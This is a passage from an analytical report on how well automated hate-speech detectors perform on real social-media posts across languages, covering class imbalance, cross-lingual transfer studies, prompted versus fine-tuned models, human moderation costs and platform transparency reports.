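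The fall in average precision from 87.2% to 9.4% exaggerates how much worse the detectors become. About two-thirds of the posts in HateCheck are hateful, so a detector that scored them at random would get nearly 70%. On a random day's tweets it would get less than 2%. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a heart condition about as rare in its data as hate is on Twitter, warns against comparing average precision between datasets for this reason. It also notes that a detector that ranked every positive case first would score 100% however rare the cases were. The low scores on *HateDay* therefore reflect errors, because the detectors rank many harmless tweets above hateful ones.

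### What the detectors get wrong

Most of the non-hateful tweets with high scores are offensive. Detectors confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones, and on an ordinary day offensive tweets are far more common. Suppose 10,000 tweets include 30 hateful and 300 offensive ones, and a detector flags 60% of the hateful tweets, 10% of the offensive ones and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 18 hateful tweets, 30 offensive ones and about 10 neutral ones, a precision of 31%. Offensive tweets make up more than half of the flags, even though the detector correctly leaves 90% of them unflagged.

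Now suppose a team searches for abuse and builds a corpus of 10,000 posts, of which 3,000 are hateful and 3,000 are offensive. The same detector would flag 1,800 of the hateful posts, 300 of the offensive ones and 4 of the others, for a precision of 86%. This corpus makes mistaking offensive posts for hateful ones look like a minor flaw.

The detectors also miss hateful tweets, and gender-based hate is over-represented among the misses in 7 of the 12 samples. This count alone is weak evidence, since a detector that missed every kind of hate equally often would show the same pattern in about half the samples by chance. But it agrees with the test by Jin and colleagues, in which Perspective missed far more hate against women than against Black people or Muslims. Together, the results make it likely that public detectors are worse at recognising misogyny than racism, at least when they score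 tweets for identity attacks.

Random samples contain too few attacks on combined identities to show whether detectors miss an even larger share of those. A larger sample from the same day has only 58 hateful tweets of any kind among 30,000 in English.

### A larger test on the same day's tweets

That larger sample comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on *HateDay*. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, they labelled 540,000 tweets. Each of the 12 samples has 30,000 random tweets, plus 15,000 selected in proportion to the attention each tweet had received.

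The 2026 labels also use a different definition of hate. *HateDay* counted attacks on people for their politics as hate. The 2026 labels follow Twitter's policy at the time, which covered race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation, among other things, but not politics.

For each language, they tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and up to five of the most downloaded open hate-speech models as of August 2024, then kept whichever had the highest average precision. That was Perspective in 11 of the 12 samples and an open English model in the United States sample. They chose the models using the same tweets on which they reported the scores, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

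The last column of the table divides each score by the share of hateful tweets in the sample, which is the score a random detector would get.

| Sample | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision | Multiple of the random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% | 51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% | 87 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% | 197 |
| German | 74 | 12% | 49 |
| English | 58 | 11% | 57 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% | 32 |
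| Indonesian | 37 | 8% | 65 |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% | 4 |
| India | 167 | 28% | 50 |
| Kenya | 59 | 10% | 51 |
| United States | 52 | 7% | 40 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 5% | 29 |

The scores for English and Kenya are within a point of those in *HateDay*, but India's fell from 42.9% to 28%. The change of definition is the most likely reason. If detectors give high scores to tweets that attack political opponents, those tweets counted as correct detections under the old definition but count as false alarms under the new one.

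The definition probably matters in Nigeria as well. The Nigerian model that *HateDay* tested came from some of the same researchers and used the same definition of hate as the labels, which should have helped it. Under Twitter's definition, Perspective had the best Nigerian score at only 5%, so the specialised Nigerian model scored no higher.

India's score is almost three times Kenya's, but hateful tweets were also almost three times as common in India, so both scores are about 50 times the random score (last column). Kenya's score of 10% is therefore poor evidence that detectors are worse at recognising hateful tweets from Kenya than from India. French and English are also similar when compared with the random score, and Indonesian is slightly higher than both.

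The gap between European and other languages remains. Hateful tweets were equally common in the two groups, at 0.29% on average, yet the best scores average about 21% for the five European languages and 6% for the other three. Turkish accounts for a large part of this gap, because no public detector in the test worked for it. *HateDay* marks Turkish as a language that Perspective does not support, and the one open Turkish model did no better than Perspective's 2%. Unclear labels do not explain the low scores, since the annotators agreed more on Turkish than on any other language (Fleiss' kappa 0.65).

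Agreement was lower elsewhere, at 0.42 for English and 0.36 for Spanish, so some apparent detector errors are disagreements about labels. The paper gives the annotators' votes for 423 tweets labelled hateful. All three annotators chose "hateful" for 103 of them, but only one did for 169. The final label for those 169 must have come from discussion or from the first author's check of every tweet with at least one "hateful" vote.

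### Do the corpora's targets explain the scores?

To help explain detectors' scores, *HateDay* compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that hateful tweets actually attacked. Detectors scored higher where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). Their scores had no statistically significant correlation with the amount of labelled data (−0.47).

If this is right, another large English corpus with the usual targets would achieve little compared with a modest corpus about the groups that people in Kenya or Indonesia actually attack. The same explanation would help account for the misogyny that detectors miss, since few corpora outside Spanish and French have gender as their most common target.

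The correlation of 0.76 is based on only 12 samples, however, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.93. The samples are also not independent, because five are mainly in English and share many corpora and detectors.

Some of the points are also very uncertain. *HateDay* found only 31 hateful tweets in Kenya. If 10 of them attacked women, the true share of Kenya's hateful tweets that attack women could be anywhere from 19% to 50%, so it is hard to tell how well any corpus matches it. The detector's score is just as uncertain. Average precision is the mean, over all the hateful tweets, of the precision at each one's rank, so with 31 hateful tweets, a single one at the very top adds 3.2 percentage points. Three at the top would be enough to produce Kenya's whole score of 9.1%, even if the detector had ranked the other 28 no better than chance.

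Differences in how common hate is could also explain the differences in average precision. In the 2026 scores, the share of hateful tweets correlates with average precision at 0.50 across the 12 samples, and at 0.77 without Turkish, which Perspective does not support. The second correlation is as strong as the one for matching targets. The labels differ from those in *HateDay*, however, and places with more hate may also happen to have better matched corpora. Twelve points are too few to separate the two effects. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that average precision is generally a poor basis for comparing models because it depends on how common the cases are. Repeating the *HateDay* analysis with a measure that does not depend on this would be an easy check.

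Perspective also complicates the explanation. It was the best detector in most samples, but its training data came largely from sources other than the academic corpora whose targets the correlation describes, so those corpora's choice of targets can't be the direct cause of its scores. Perhaps Perspective's developers and academic teams overlooked the same groups, or perhaps some groups attract more explicit abuse, which is easier to collect and detect.

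The finding about the amount of data is more robust, although it is the one that did not reach significance. With 12 points, a correlation of −0.47 is compatible with true values from about −0.82 to 0.14. This range makes it unlikely that simply having more labelled posts in a language improves real-world detection. English, for example, has the most data but a middling score.

An experiment would be a better test than a correlation. Researchers could train one model on corpora with the usual targets and another on the same number of posts with targets in the proportions found in the random tweets, then test both on the same held-out tweets from one country. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for the 12 samples.

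### What newer models change

The models in *HateDay* date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 test included a newer one, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. Its prompt defined hate speech and asked for a yes or no. GPT-5.1 caught a high share of the hateful tweets but with very low precision, much like the older models.

Some of the model's false alarms may be tweets that the prompt had asked it to flag. The prompt told GPT-5.1 to count "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as hate, whereas the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. The researchers also used only one prompt, without examples from the annotators, and the model's yes-or-no answers gave no score on which to set a stricter cut-off. The result shows that a strong model with a reasonable definition isn't enough, but not how well such a model could do.

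*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared language models with human labels for toxicity, a broader category than hate, on 60,668 comments, of which people had marked 7.5% as toxic. With no limit on how many comments it could flag, Anthropic's Sonnet flagged 27.1%. It caught about three-quarters of the toxic comments, but only about one flag in five was right. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that Sonnet flagged only the 7.5% of comments it scored highest, 38% of its flags were right, and it caught 38% of the toxic comments.

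A better cut-off nearly doubled precision but halved recall. The trade-off would be harsher for hate speech. If 0.3% of posts were hateful and Sonnet's original error rates stayed the same, only about one in a hundred flagged posts would be hateful.

*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested detection on Bluesky, a rival of Twitter. GPT-4o mini screened the 2,000 most reposted English posts from January to April 2026, and the larger GPT-4o checked the posts it flagged. The researchers then read the 12 that remained. Three were clearly hateful, three were borderline, and six were irony, political commentary or off topic. On a separate set of 133 posts that people had labelled, GPT-4o was right 97.7% of the time but found only one of the three hateful posts in that set. Popular posts are not a random sample, three hateful posts are too few to prove much, and both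 models are now old.

No published test on representative posts seems to cover the models released in 2026, which may well do better. But the confusion between hateful and offensive language partly reflects disagreement among annotators, and even a more capable model can't match all of their labels.

Perspective, the detector that scored best in 11 of the 12 samples, will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will not help users move to another tool. Researchers will then be unable to repeat the old tests with Perspective, and for languages such as Indonesian, the test included only one open alternative.

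### What human review would cost

Poor classifiers can still help moderators decide what to read first. In the 2026 test, the 3.2% of tweets that the best model for each language scored highest contained about half of the hateful ones. A moderator who read only those would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 340 when reading at random.

Catching the other half is much harder, because those tweets are scattered among ordinary ones. *HateDay* concluded that high rates of moderation are possible only with substantial human oversight, and Tonneau and colleagues estimated the cost. They assumed that three moderators read each tweet, that each reads 100 tweets an hour, and that every position is staffed eight hours a day all year. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages would then take 26,654 positions and cost about $840 million a year, or 16.6% of Twitter's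 2021 revenue.

At that level, moderators would review about 7 million tweets a day, roughly 7% of all posts in those languages excluding retweets. About one in 40 would be hateful. English accounts for half of the cost because it has the most tweets and the highest wages. The estimate is based on wages of $20 an hour for reviewers of English and $4.53 for reviewers of Arabic, adjusted to prices in Egypt, so the total would be higher if everyone earned the same.

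The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 2.8% of revenue if a single moderator checks each tweet, at a rate of 200 an hour. But each tweet would then get 18 seconds and no second opinion, even though the study's annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.50). The estimate also leaves out managers, training and software.

A cheaper aim is to reduce how many people see the hate. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares when the data were collected, ten minutes after posting. The 11% with the most engagement accounted for 80% of the total. If moderators read the tweets that combine a high hate score with high engagement, they could prevent 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets for 7.9% of revenue, under the same assumptions. The paper also gives 2.9%, but the fuller calculation in its supplement gives 7.9%. The 7.9% figure is below the largest fine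 possible under the UK's Online Safety Act (10% of revenue) and above the largest under the EU's Digital Services Act (6%), although neither law requires a platform to moderate all eight languages worldwide. Moderating English alone to this level would cost 1.3%.

Engagement is a questionable measure of harm, especially for misogyny. The ranking multiplies each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its engagement, so a tweet that nobody has liked, answered or shared gets a combined score of zero, however high its hate score. Moderators would read it last, if at all. More than half of the tweets in the language samples were replies, and a threat in a reply may reach only the woman it is meant for.

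## Whether data in one language can stand in for another

The tests on a random day's tweets covered eight languages and four countries. In most other languages, developers have few labelled posts or none, and must either rely on a model's earlier training or use labelled posts from another language. Five approaches are common, and developers often combine them.

| Approach | What the developer does | Local labels needed for training |
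|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Gives a language model a definition of hate speech and asks it about each post | None |
| Translation | Translates an English corpus and trains on the result, or translates each new post into English for an English detector | None |
| Cross-lingual transfer | Fine-tunes a multilingual model on one language and runs it on another | None |
| Pooling | Fine-tunes one model on corpora in many languages | Usually some |
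| Few-shot fine-tuning | Trains a model further on a small number of local posts | Tens to hundreds |

Transfer can work because a multilingual model, already trained on unlabelled text in many languages, tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. If it learns from English labels to flag an insult, it may also flag a Persian insult that means the same, but it cannot learn from those labels about a usage that English lacks. Similarly, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity note that translating posts into English can be a good strategy for detection but may lose the posts' social and cultural context.

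### Curses that look like misogyny

An early study found that transfer worked worse for misogyny than for hate against immigrants. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained mBERT, an early multilingual model, on English, Italian or Spanish tweets and tested it on all three languages. These are the macro-F1 scores on Italian tweets:

| Training language | Hate against women | Hate against immigrants |
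|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Spanish | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Although Spanish is much closer to Italian than English is, Spanish data was the better substitute for Italian data only for hate speech against immigrants. English data was better for hate speech against women.

Nozza traced the failure to swearing. Italians often curse with a phrase that literally pairs a pig with a prostitute, much as an English speaker might say "damn it". One harmless test tweet uses it to ask how anyone can break a washing machine. Phrases like this appear in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets. The model trained on Italian labelled 291 of those tweets correctly, while a model trained only on the other languages labelled 9 correctly.

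When Nozza removed these phrases from the data, the score for transfer from English to Italian rose from 0.45 to 0.66. Adding 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25, to the English and Spanish ones raised the score from 0.44 to 0.66. A stronger multilingual model, XLM-R, reached 0.60 from English alone, 20 points below the version trained on Italian.

The curse is so common in the test set partly because the corpus's creators searched for keywords. Both the curse and misogyny would be rarer in ordinary traffic, so harmless uses of the curse could still outnumber real attacks among the posts a detector flags.

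### How far a few local examples go

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), Röttger, Nozza and colleagues measured how many posts in the target language a developer needs to build a hate-speech detector. They fine-tuned models on random samples of 10 to 2,000 posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, with ten samples of each size. They had first trained some of these models on 20,000 English posts.

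Most of the benefit of adding Italian posts came from the first 200. An Italian-only model scored 0.40 with 20 posts, 0.73 with 200 and 0.79 with 2,000. English data helped mainly when there were few Italian posts. A model first trained on English tweets scored 0.66 with 20 Italian posts but only 0.76 with 2,000, slightly below the Italian-only model.

The scores roughly follow the formula

F1 = a + b × ln(N)

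where N is the number of local posts, and a and b are constants for each model and language. Each doubling of N therefore adds the same amount, about 5.5 points for the Spanish-only model and 2.5 for one that had trained on English first. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 posts brings the same gain as going from 10 to 20, for a hundred times as much labelling.

The figure of 200 posts understates how much labelling is needed. Between 12% and 42% of posts in the five corpora were hateful, but 200 random posts from ordinary traffic might include two hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues also set aside 500 labelled posts for tuning and 2,000 for testing in each language (300 and 1,000 in Arabic), and they acknowledge that labelling these costs money too.

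More local data sometimes lowered a detector's score on a separate test. Röttger and colleagues also tested their models on Multilingual HateCheck, which has about 3,000 short test posts in each of ten languages. The best model had trained first on English. As its training data in each language grew from 20 posts to 2,000, its score fell from 0.57 to 0.33 on the Hindi test posts and from 0.60 to 0.31 on the Arabic ones. A program that never answers "hateful" scores 0.23. Over the same range, the model's scores rose on the Hindi and Arabic corpora that supplied the training data.

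The likely reason is that both corpora are narrow. The Hindi tweets came from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from a search for hostility between Islamic sects. Models trained on them learned those topics and began to miss other kinds of hate. A local corpus about politics may therefore be poor training data for detecting misogyny in the same language.

### Fourteen languages against each other

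*When Does Hate Transfer?*, by Zahra Bokaei, Walid Magdy and Bonnie Webber at the University of Edinburgh, tests transfer much more broadly. The researchers fine-tuned the model Llama 3 8B separately on each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14, which gives a table of 196 scores. They repeated this with two smaller Google models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Part of the Gemma 4 table looks like this:

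| Tested on | Trained on Arabic | Urdu | Indonesian | English | Spanish | Chinese | The test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Malay | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| French | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Korean | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

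About half the posts in most of the test sets are hateful, so random guessing would score about 0.50. Many pairs of training and test languages score no higher. A model trained on Spanish, for example, does no better than guessing on Persian or Korean. But an Urdu model does as well on Hindi as a Hindi model, and an Indonesian model does as well on Malay as a Malay one.

The researchers looked for groups of languages that transfer well among themselves and found five:

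- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- French, Spanish, English and German

Urdu and Indonesian each belong to two groups, and Turkish belongs to none. The same groups appeared with all three models.

The choice of source language can matter a lot. Llama 3 scored 0.80 on Persian when trained on either Arabic or Persian data, but 0.56 when trained on English data. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Persian data gave only 0.63 on Arabic, and Indonesian data gave 0.78 on Malay while Malay data gave 0.63 on Indonesian. The Persian and Malay training sets are among the smallest, which probably explains much of the difference between directions.

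### Pooling everything or only relatives

Bokaei and colleagues then pooled the training data in three ways: all of it (about 97,000 posts), 2,000 posts from each language, and only the languages within a group. The table gives Llama 3's scores for nine of the 14 languages.

| Test language | Own training posts | Own data only | All data pooled | 2,000 per language | Own group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
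| English | 9,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Persian | 2,060 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

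Pooling all the data helped English, French, Spanish, German, Turkish, Urdu and Indonesian by two to five points and hurt the other seven languages, with Persian and Malay losing 16 points each. The paper attributes the losses to imbalance, because large corpora obscure the signals specific to smaller languages. That can't be the whole explanation, since Bengali contributed as many posts as English and still lost 13 points. Giving each language an equal share didn't solve the problem either. The equal pool contained nearly all the available Persian posts, and the Persian score still fell by 13 points, so the posts in other languages must have done harm.

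Conflicting labels are one plausible cause, since the 14 corpora come from different teams with different definitions of hate. By contrast, pooling helped slightly in *AfriHate*, which labelled tweets in 15 African languages under a single scheme. A model trained on all 15 averaged 0.78, against 0.76 for separate models, and no language lost more than a point. The two results are not directly comparable, because the *AfriHate* model had already been trained on unlabelled text in all 15 languages.

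Pooling data within a group of languages improved scores for 12 of the 13 languages that belong to a group, while Korean stayed level. The average gain was small, about three points by the figures in the table, although the paper's text gives 5.62. The Persian test set has only 230 posts, so a score of 0.80 on it is uncertain by about five points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than that because every model was tested on the same posts.

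The researchers also formed the groups from the same scores they later used to evaluate them, so they ran a further check that left each language out of its own group's training data. In this check, a model trained on Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian scored 0.83 on Persian, better than a model trained on Persian. This would be the study's strongest evidence that related languages can replace local data, but it is hard to reconcile with the other results. A model trained without Arabic scored 0.93 on Arabic in the same check, yet neither Gemma model scored above 0.71 on Arabic when trained on a single other language. For all four languages in the group, the scores and the reported variation between runs are identical whether or not the training data included the language being tested. The check needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

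### What predicts transfer

Bokaei and colleagues correlated the transfer score with three measurements across the 182 pairs of different languages. The correlation was strongest for linguistic similarity (0.46), which compares grammatical and other features recorded in a database of languages. It was weaker for overlap in the years when the posts were collected (0.35) and weakest for the difference in the number of hateful training posts (−0.19).

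None of the three measurements can explain why Arabic helps Persian more than Persian helps Arabic, because each has the same value in both directions. The size measurement is especially unhelpful because it treats transfer from a large corpus to a small one the same as the reverse. It probably understates how much a large source corpus helps.

The French, Spanish, English and German posts come from collections that the paper credits to the same team, over the same years. Some of the good transfer among these languages may therefore be due to this shared origin rather than to shared grammar.

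Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of changing language from the effect of changing corpus. They trained mBERT on one English corpus of offensive language and tested it on a second corpus with English, French and Arabic parts. Any drop in performance on the English part must come from the change of corpus, since the language is the same, and they attributed any further drop on the French or Arabic part to language. The change of corpus accounted for most of the loss. They also cite an earlier study in which moving between four English corpora lowered performance by 2 to 30 points.

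Ren and colleagues conclude that the balance of classes in the target data matters more than the distance between languages. With only three languages, this is weak evidence against the importance of linguistic similarity, particularly because macro-F1 depends on class balance. The Edinburgh study equalised the classes in most of its corpora, which may have made the effect of language easier to see. But it has only one test set per language, so unlike Ren and colleagues' study, it cannot separate the effect of language from that of the corpus.

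Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture partly explains transfer results that similarity does not. They read posts that models classified correctly only after transfer. A model trained on Spanish detected Chinese posts that openly insulted feminists, but missed one that used a story about a Tang emperor's downfall to belittle women. A model trained on Korean did better on such indirect posts. They call the cultural explanation a hypothesis because they did not measure cultural similarity. Shared topics could explain the Korean model's better results equally well, for instance if arguments about feminism are common in both the Korean and the Chinese data.

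The study does not report separate scores for misogyny. Its dataset table lists a 2018 study of religious hate as the source of the Arabic posts, so the success of Arabic data on Persian may be weak evidence that it would work for Persian misogyny.

The balanced test sets also make the detectors look much better than they would on real posts. Suppose a score of 0.80 means that a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If 1% of posts are hateful, only about 4 in 100 flagged posts will be hateful. That rises to about 20 in 100 at 0.96, the English score, and falls to fewer than 2 in 100 at 0.64, the Persian score after pooling everything. Even the English figure assumes that ordinary posts resemble those in the corpus. On the random English tweets in *HateDay*, the best public detectors reached an average precision of only about 10%.

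### Prompted models against trained ones

Most multilingual comparisons of prompting and training use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with models trained on part of a labelled corpus in each of three languages. The corpora contain between 4,492 and 6,334 posts each, and annotators also marked the words that made a post hateful. The table shows these results alongside those of the two larger studies. The scores are macro-F1, and GPT-4o received no examples.

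| Study | Language | GPT-4o, prompted | Trained on labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does Hate Transfer?* | English | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| | Chinese | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| | Persian | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| | Urdu | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Rehman and colleagues | English | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| | Telugu | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| | Hindi | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| *AfriHate* | Average of 15 languages | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| | Tigrinya | 0.46 | 0.78 |
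| | Algerian Arabic | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Training on labelled posts gave better results in almost every comparison, usually by a wider margin outside English. The marked words in *X-MuTeST* accounted for only two to four points of the lead, and ordinary fine-tuning accounted for the rest.

Problems with the tests partly explain some of GPT-4o's low scores. People had typed the Telugu comments in Latin letters, and the team used a program to convert them to Telugu script. Rehman and colleagues suspect that conversion errors hurt the prompted models. The trained models saw the same errors but could adapt to them. On Hindi, GPT-4o was right about 55% of the time, while always answering "not hate" would have been right for about two-thirds of posts, so GPT-4o must have wrongly flagged far too many posts as hate.

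A trained model also has an advantage unrelated to language, because it learns which posts this particular team called hateful and may learn the topics the team searched for. A prompted model has only the definition. The drop that Röttger and colleagues saw in Hindi and Arabic suggests that trained models would lose some of their lead on posts collected in another way.

Trained models can also lose their lead over prompted ones when hateful examples are very scarce. *AfriHate* reports 150 hateful tweets in Yoruba, at least 100 of them in the test set, which would leave at most 50 for training and tuning. On the hateful class, the model trained on Yoruba alone scored an F1 of 0.07 and the pooled model 0.12, while GPT-4o with 20 examples in its prompt scored 0.53. Scarcity does not always have this effect, since isiZulu has about as few hateful tweets and its trained model scored 0.69.

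Giving GPT-4o twenty examples raised its average in *AfriHate* from 0.63 to 0.72, still six points below the trained model. Newer models depend less on examples. In the Edinburgh study, the small open model Gemma 4 averaged 0.65 without examples, the same as GPT-4o and nine points better than Gemma 3.

### Sexism and misogyny with recent models

On sexism, prompted models from 2025 and 2026 perform roughly as well as small trained models. They scored two or three points higher in *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* and on Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic comments, but three points lower on Koch and colleagues' stance labels. In Polish, GPT-5.5 agreed with an expert on 79 of 100 comments, while the best trained classifier in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* labelled 78% of its test comments correctly.

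Developing a model for a language does not ensure that it can classify misogyny well in that language when prompted. PLLuM and Bielik, two language models developed for Polish, correctly classified 52% and 43% of the Polish comments as misogyny, stereotyping or neutral. Always answering "neutral" would have been right on 51%.

These four comparisons use different tasks and small test sets, and nobody seems to have run the 2026 models on the 14 languages of the Edinburgh study. So it is unclear whether the gap has closed because the models improved or because these tasks suit them better. There is hardly any evidence about misogyny for most African languages. *AfriHate* has 384 labels for hate targeting gender across its 15 languages, and 228 of them are in Swahili and isiXhosa.

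### Whether local corpora are still necessary

The case for doing without local corpora has become much stronger. A prompted model can be extended to a new language without new labelled data, improves when its developer releases a better version, and isn't skewed towards the narrow topics of one corpus. It also spares annotators hours of reading abuse. Few of the world's languages will ever have thousands of labelled posts, so waiting for local corpora would leave most people with no detector.

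But a prompted model can fail without anyone noticing. In the Edinburgh study, GPT-4o scored 0.82 in English and 0.45 in Urdu. A platform with no labelled Urdu posts would have had no reason to suspect such a low score. It also can't easily estimate the score from similar languages. GPT-4o scored 0.53 in Twi and 0.75 in Yoruba, though both are West African languages with little labelled data. Every claim that a model handles a language well, including the favourable results for Hausa and Arabic, depends on labelled posts in that language.

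Local people have to label at least some of the posts in such a test. A translated English test set would contain no Italian curses, so a detector could pass it and still flag every Italian curse. If a language model labels the posts, the test will probably miss mistakes that similar models make, because the labels will contain the same mistakes.

A test set does not need to be very large. With 200 hateful and 200 harmless posts, a detector's recall of 80% would be uncertain by about six points. That would be precise enough to show GPT-4o's failure in Urdu, but not to confirm the three-point gains from pooling related languages. At the roughly $3.60 that Rahman and colleagues paid to find and label each hateful tweet in English, 200 hateful posts would cost about $720. The price could be quite different in other languages. *AfriHate* reports that the usual crowdsourcing sites had no annotators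 for African languages, so its team had to recruit and train native speakers.

A team that has run this test nearly has the data it needs to improve its detector. About 25 Italian tweets raised a borrowed misogyny detector's score by 22 points, and most of the gain in the later experiments came from the first 200 posts. The team would need to keep the posts it trains on separate from those it tests on. If it uses one model for every language, it should also retest the model on the other languages. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on all the languages together lowered the model's English score by three to four points, and fine-tuning on a few new posts alone lowered it by four to nine times as much.

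## What is known about the systems platforms use

Platforms are best placed to test detectors in every language they serve because they hold the posts, the users' reports and the moderators' decisions. They publish little of this data, so researchers mostly test public models and draw inferences about the private ones.

A platform's private detector may do much better than a public one, because it can use the sender's history, the post being replied to or a sudden wave of reports, and its developers may have trained it on years of moderators' decisions. Public detectors' low scores on Turkish hate speech or misogynoir therefore don't show that Facebook's or TikTok's detectors do as badly. Those scores apply directly only to services that use public tools.

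Outsiders can see what a platform leaves online more easily than how it decides what to remove. For a 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues checked whether 540,000 tweets were still online after five months. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any that users had deleted themselves. Other things being equal, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets, even violent ones, were not detectably more likely to disappear. Language made no detectable difference either, although the samples could have revealed only large differences.

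The audit can't show whether Twitter's detector missed the tweets or the company saw them and did nothing. Twitter also changed owners during the five months. But the audit shows that a count of removals reveals little. Twitter's report for the second half of 2021 had presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most.

### Which languages the tools support

Google's Perspective still works in early December 2026, weeks before its closure, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February. A vendor directory lists Perspective as covering 18 languages.

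The obvious replacements are guard models, language models trained to judge whether a text is unsafe. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, PolyGuard's developers report that it covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's developers report 119, though much of the multilingual training data was machine-translated from English. Covering a language does not guarantee good performance in it, as PolyGuard did worst in Arabic and Hindi in the paper's own test, and both are among its 17 languages.

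### What the European reports disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language of the member states. Arabic, Hindi and Kiswahili are not among these languages, so the act does not require accuracy figures for them.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight social networks' reports for the second half of 2025, the first in a common format. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered 7. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts.

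The platforms' overall figures cover moderation in general, not hate speech alone. They are still informative, because accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) together determine what share of the tested items broke the rules:

share = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

The last column of the table applies this formula, allowing for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
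|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 75% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | None fits |

A program that never flagged anything would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%, because only about 1,080 of every 100,000 items broke the rules. YouTube's system caught one or two of those 1,080. Recall this low may reflect how YouTube counted more than how well its detector worked.

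TikTok's recall figure is not comparable with Facebook's, though it is far higher. If 96% of the items in TikTok's calculation broke the rules, its detector or reviewers had probably already flagged them, so abuse that nobody noticed would not count as a miss. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may well be the more informative figure.

All this assumes that each platform calculated its three figures on the same items. Snapchat cannot have done so, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.89, and it reported a lower one. Its figures may be averages over countries.

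Platforms must also file a record of each moderation decision in a public EU database, but the figures there often differ from those in the platforms' own reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained 0.17 million. The records contain no text from the posts, so outsiders cannot check whether a decision was right. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com, none of them social networks, filled in the field for the language of the content.

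### Moderators by language

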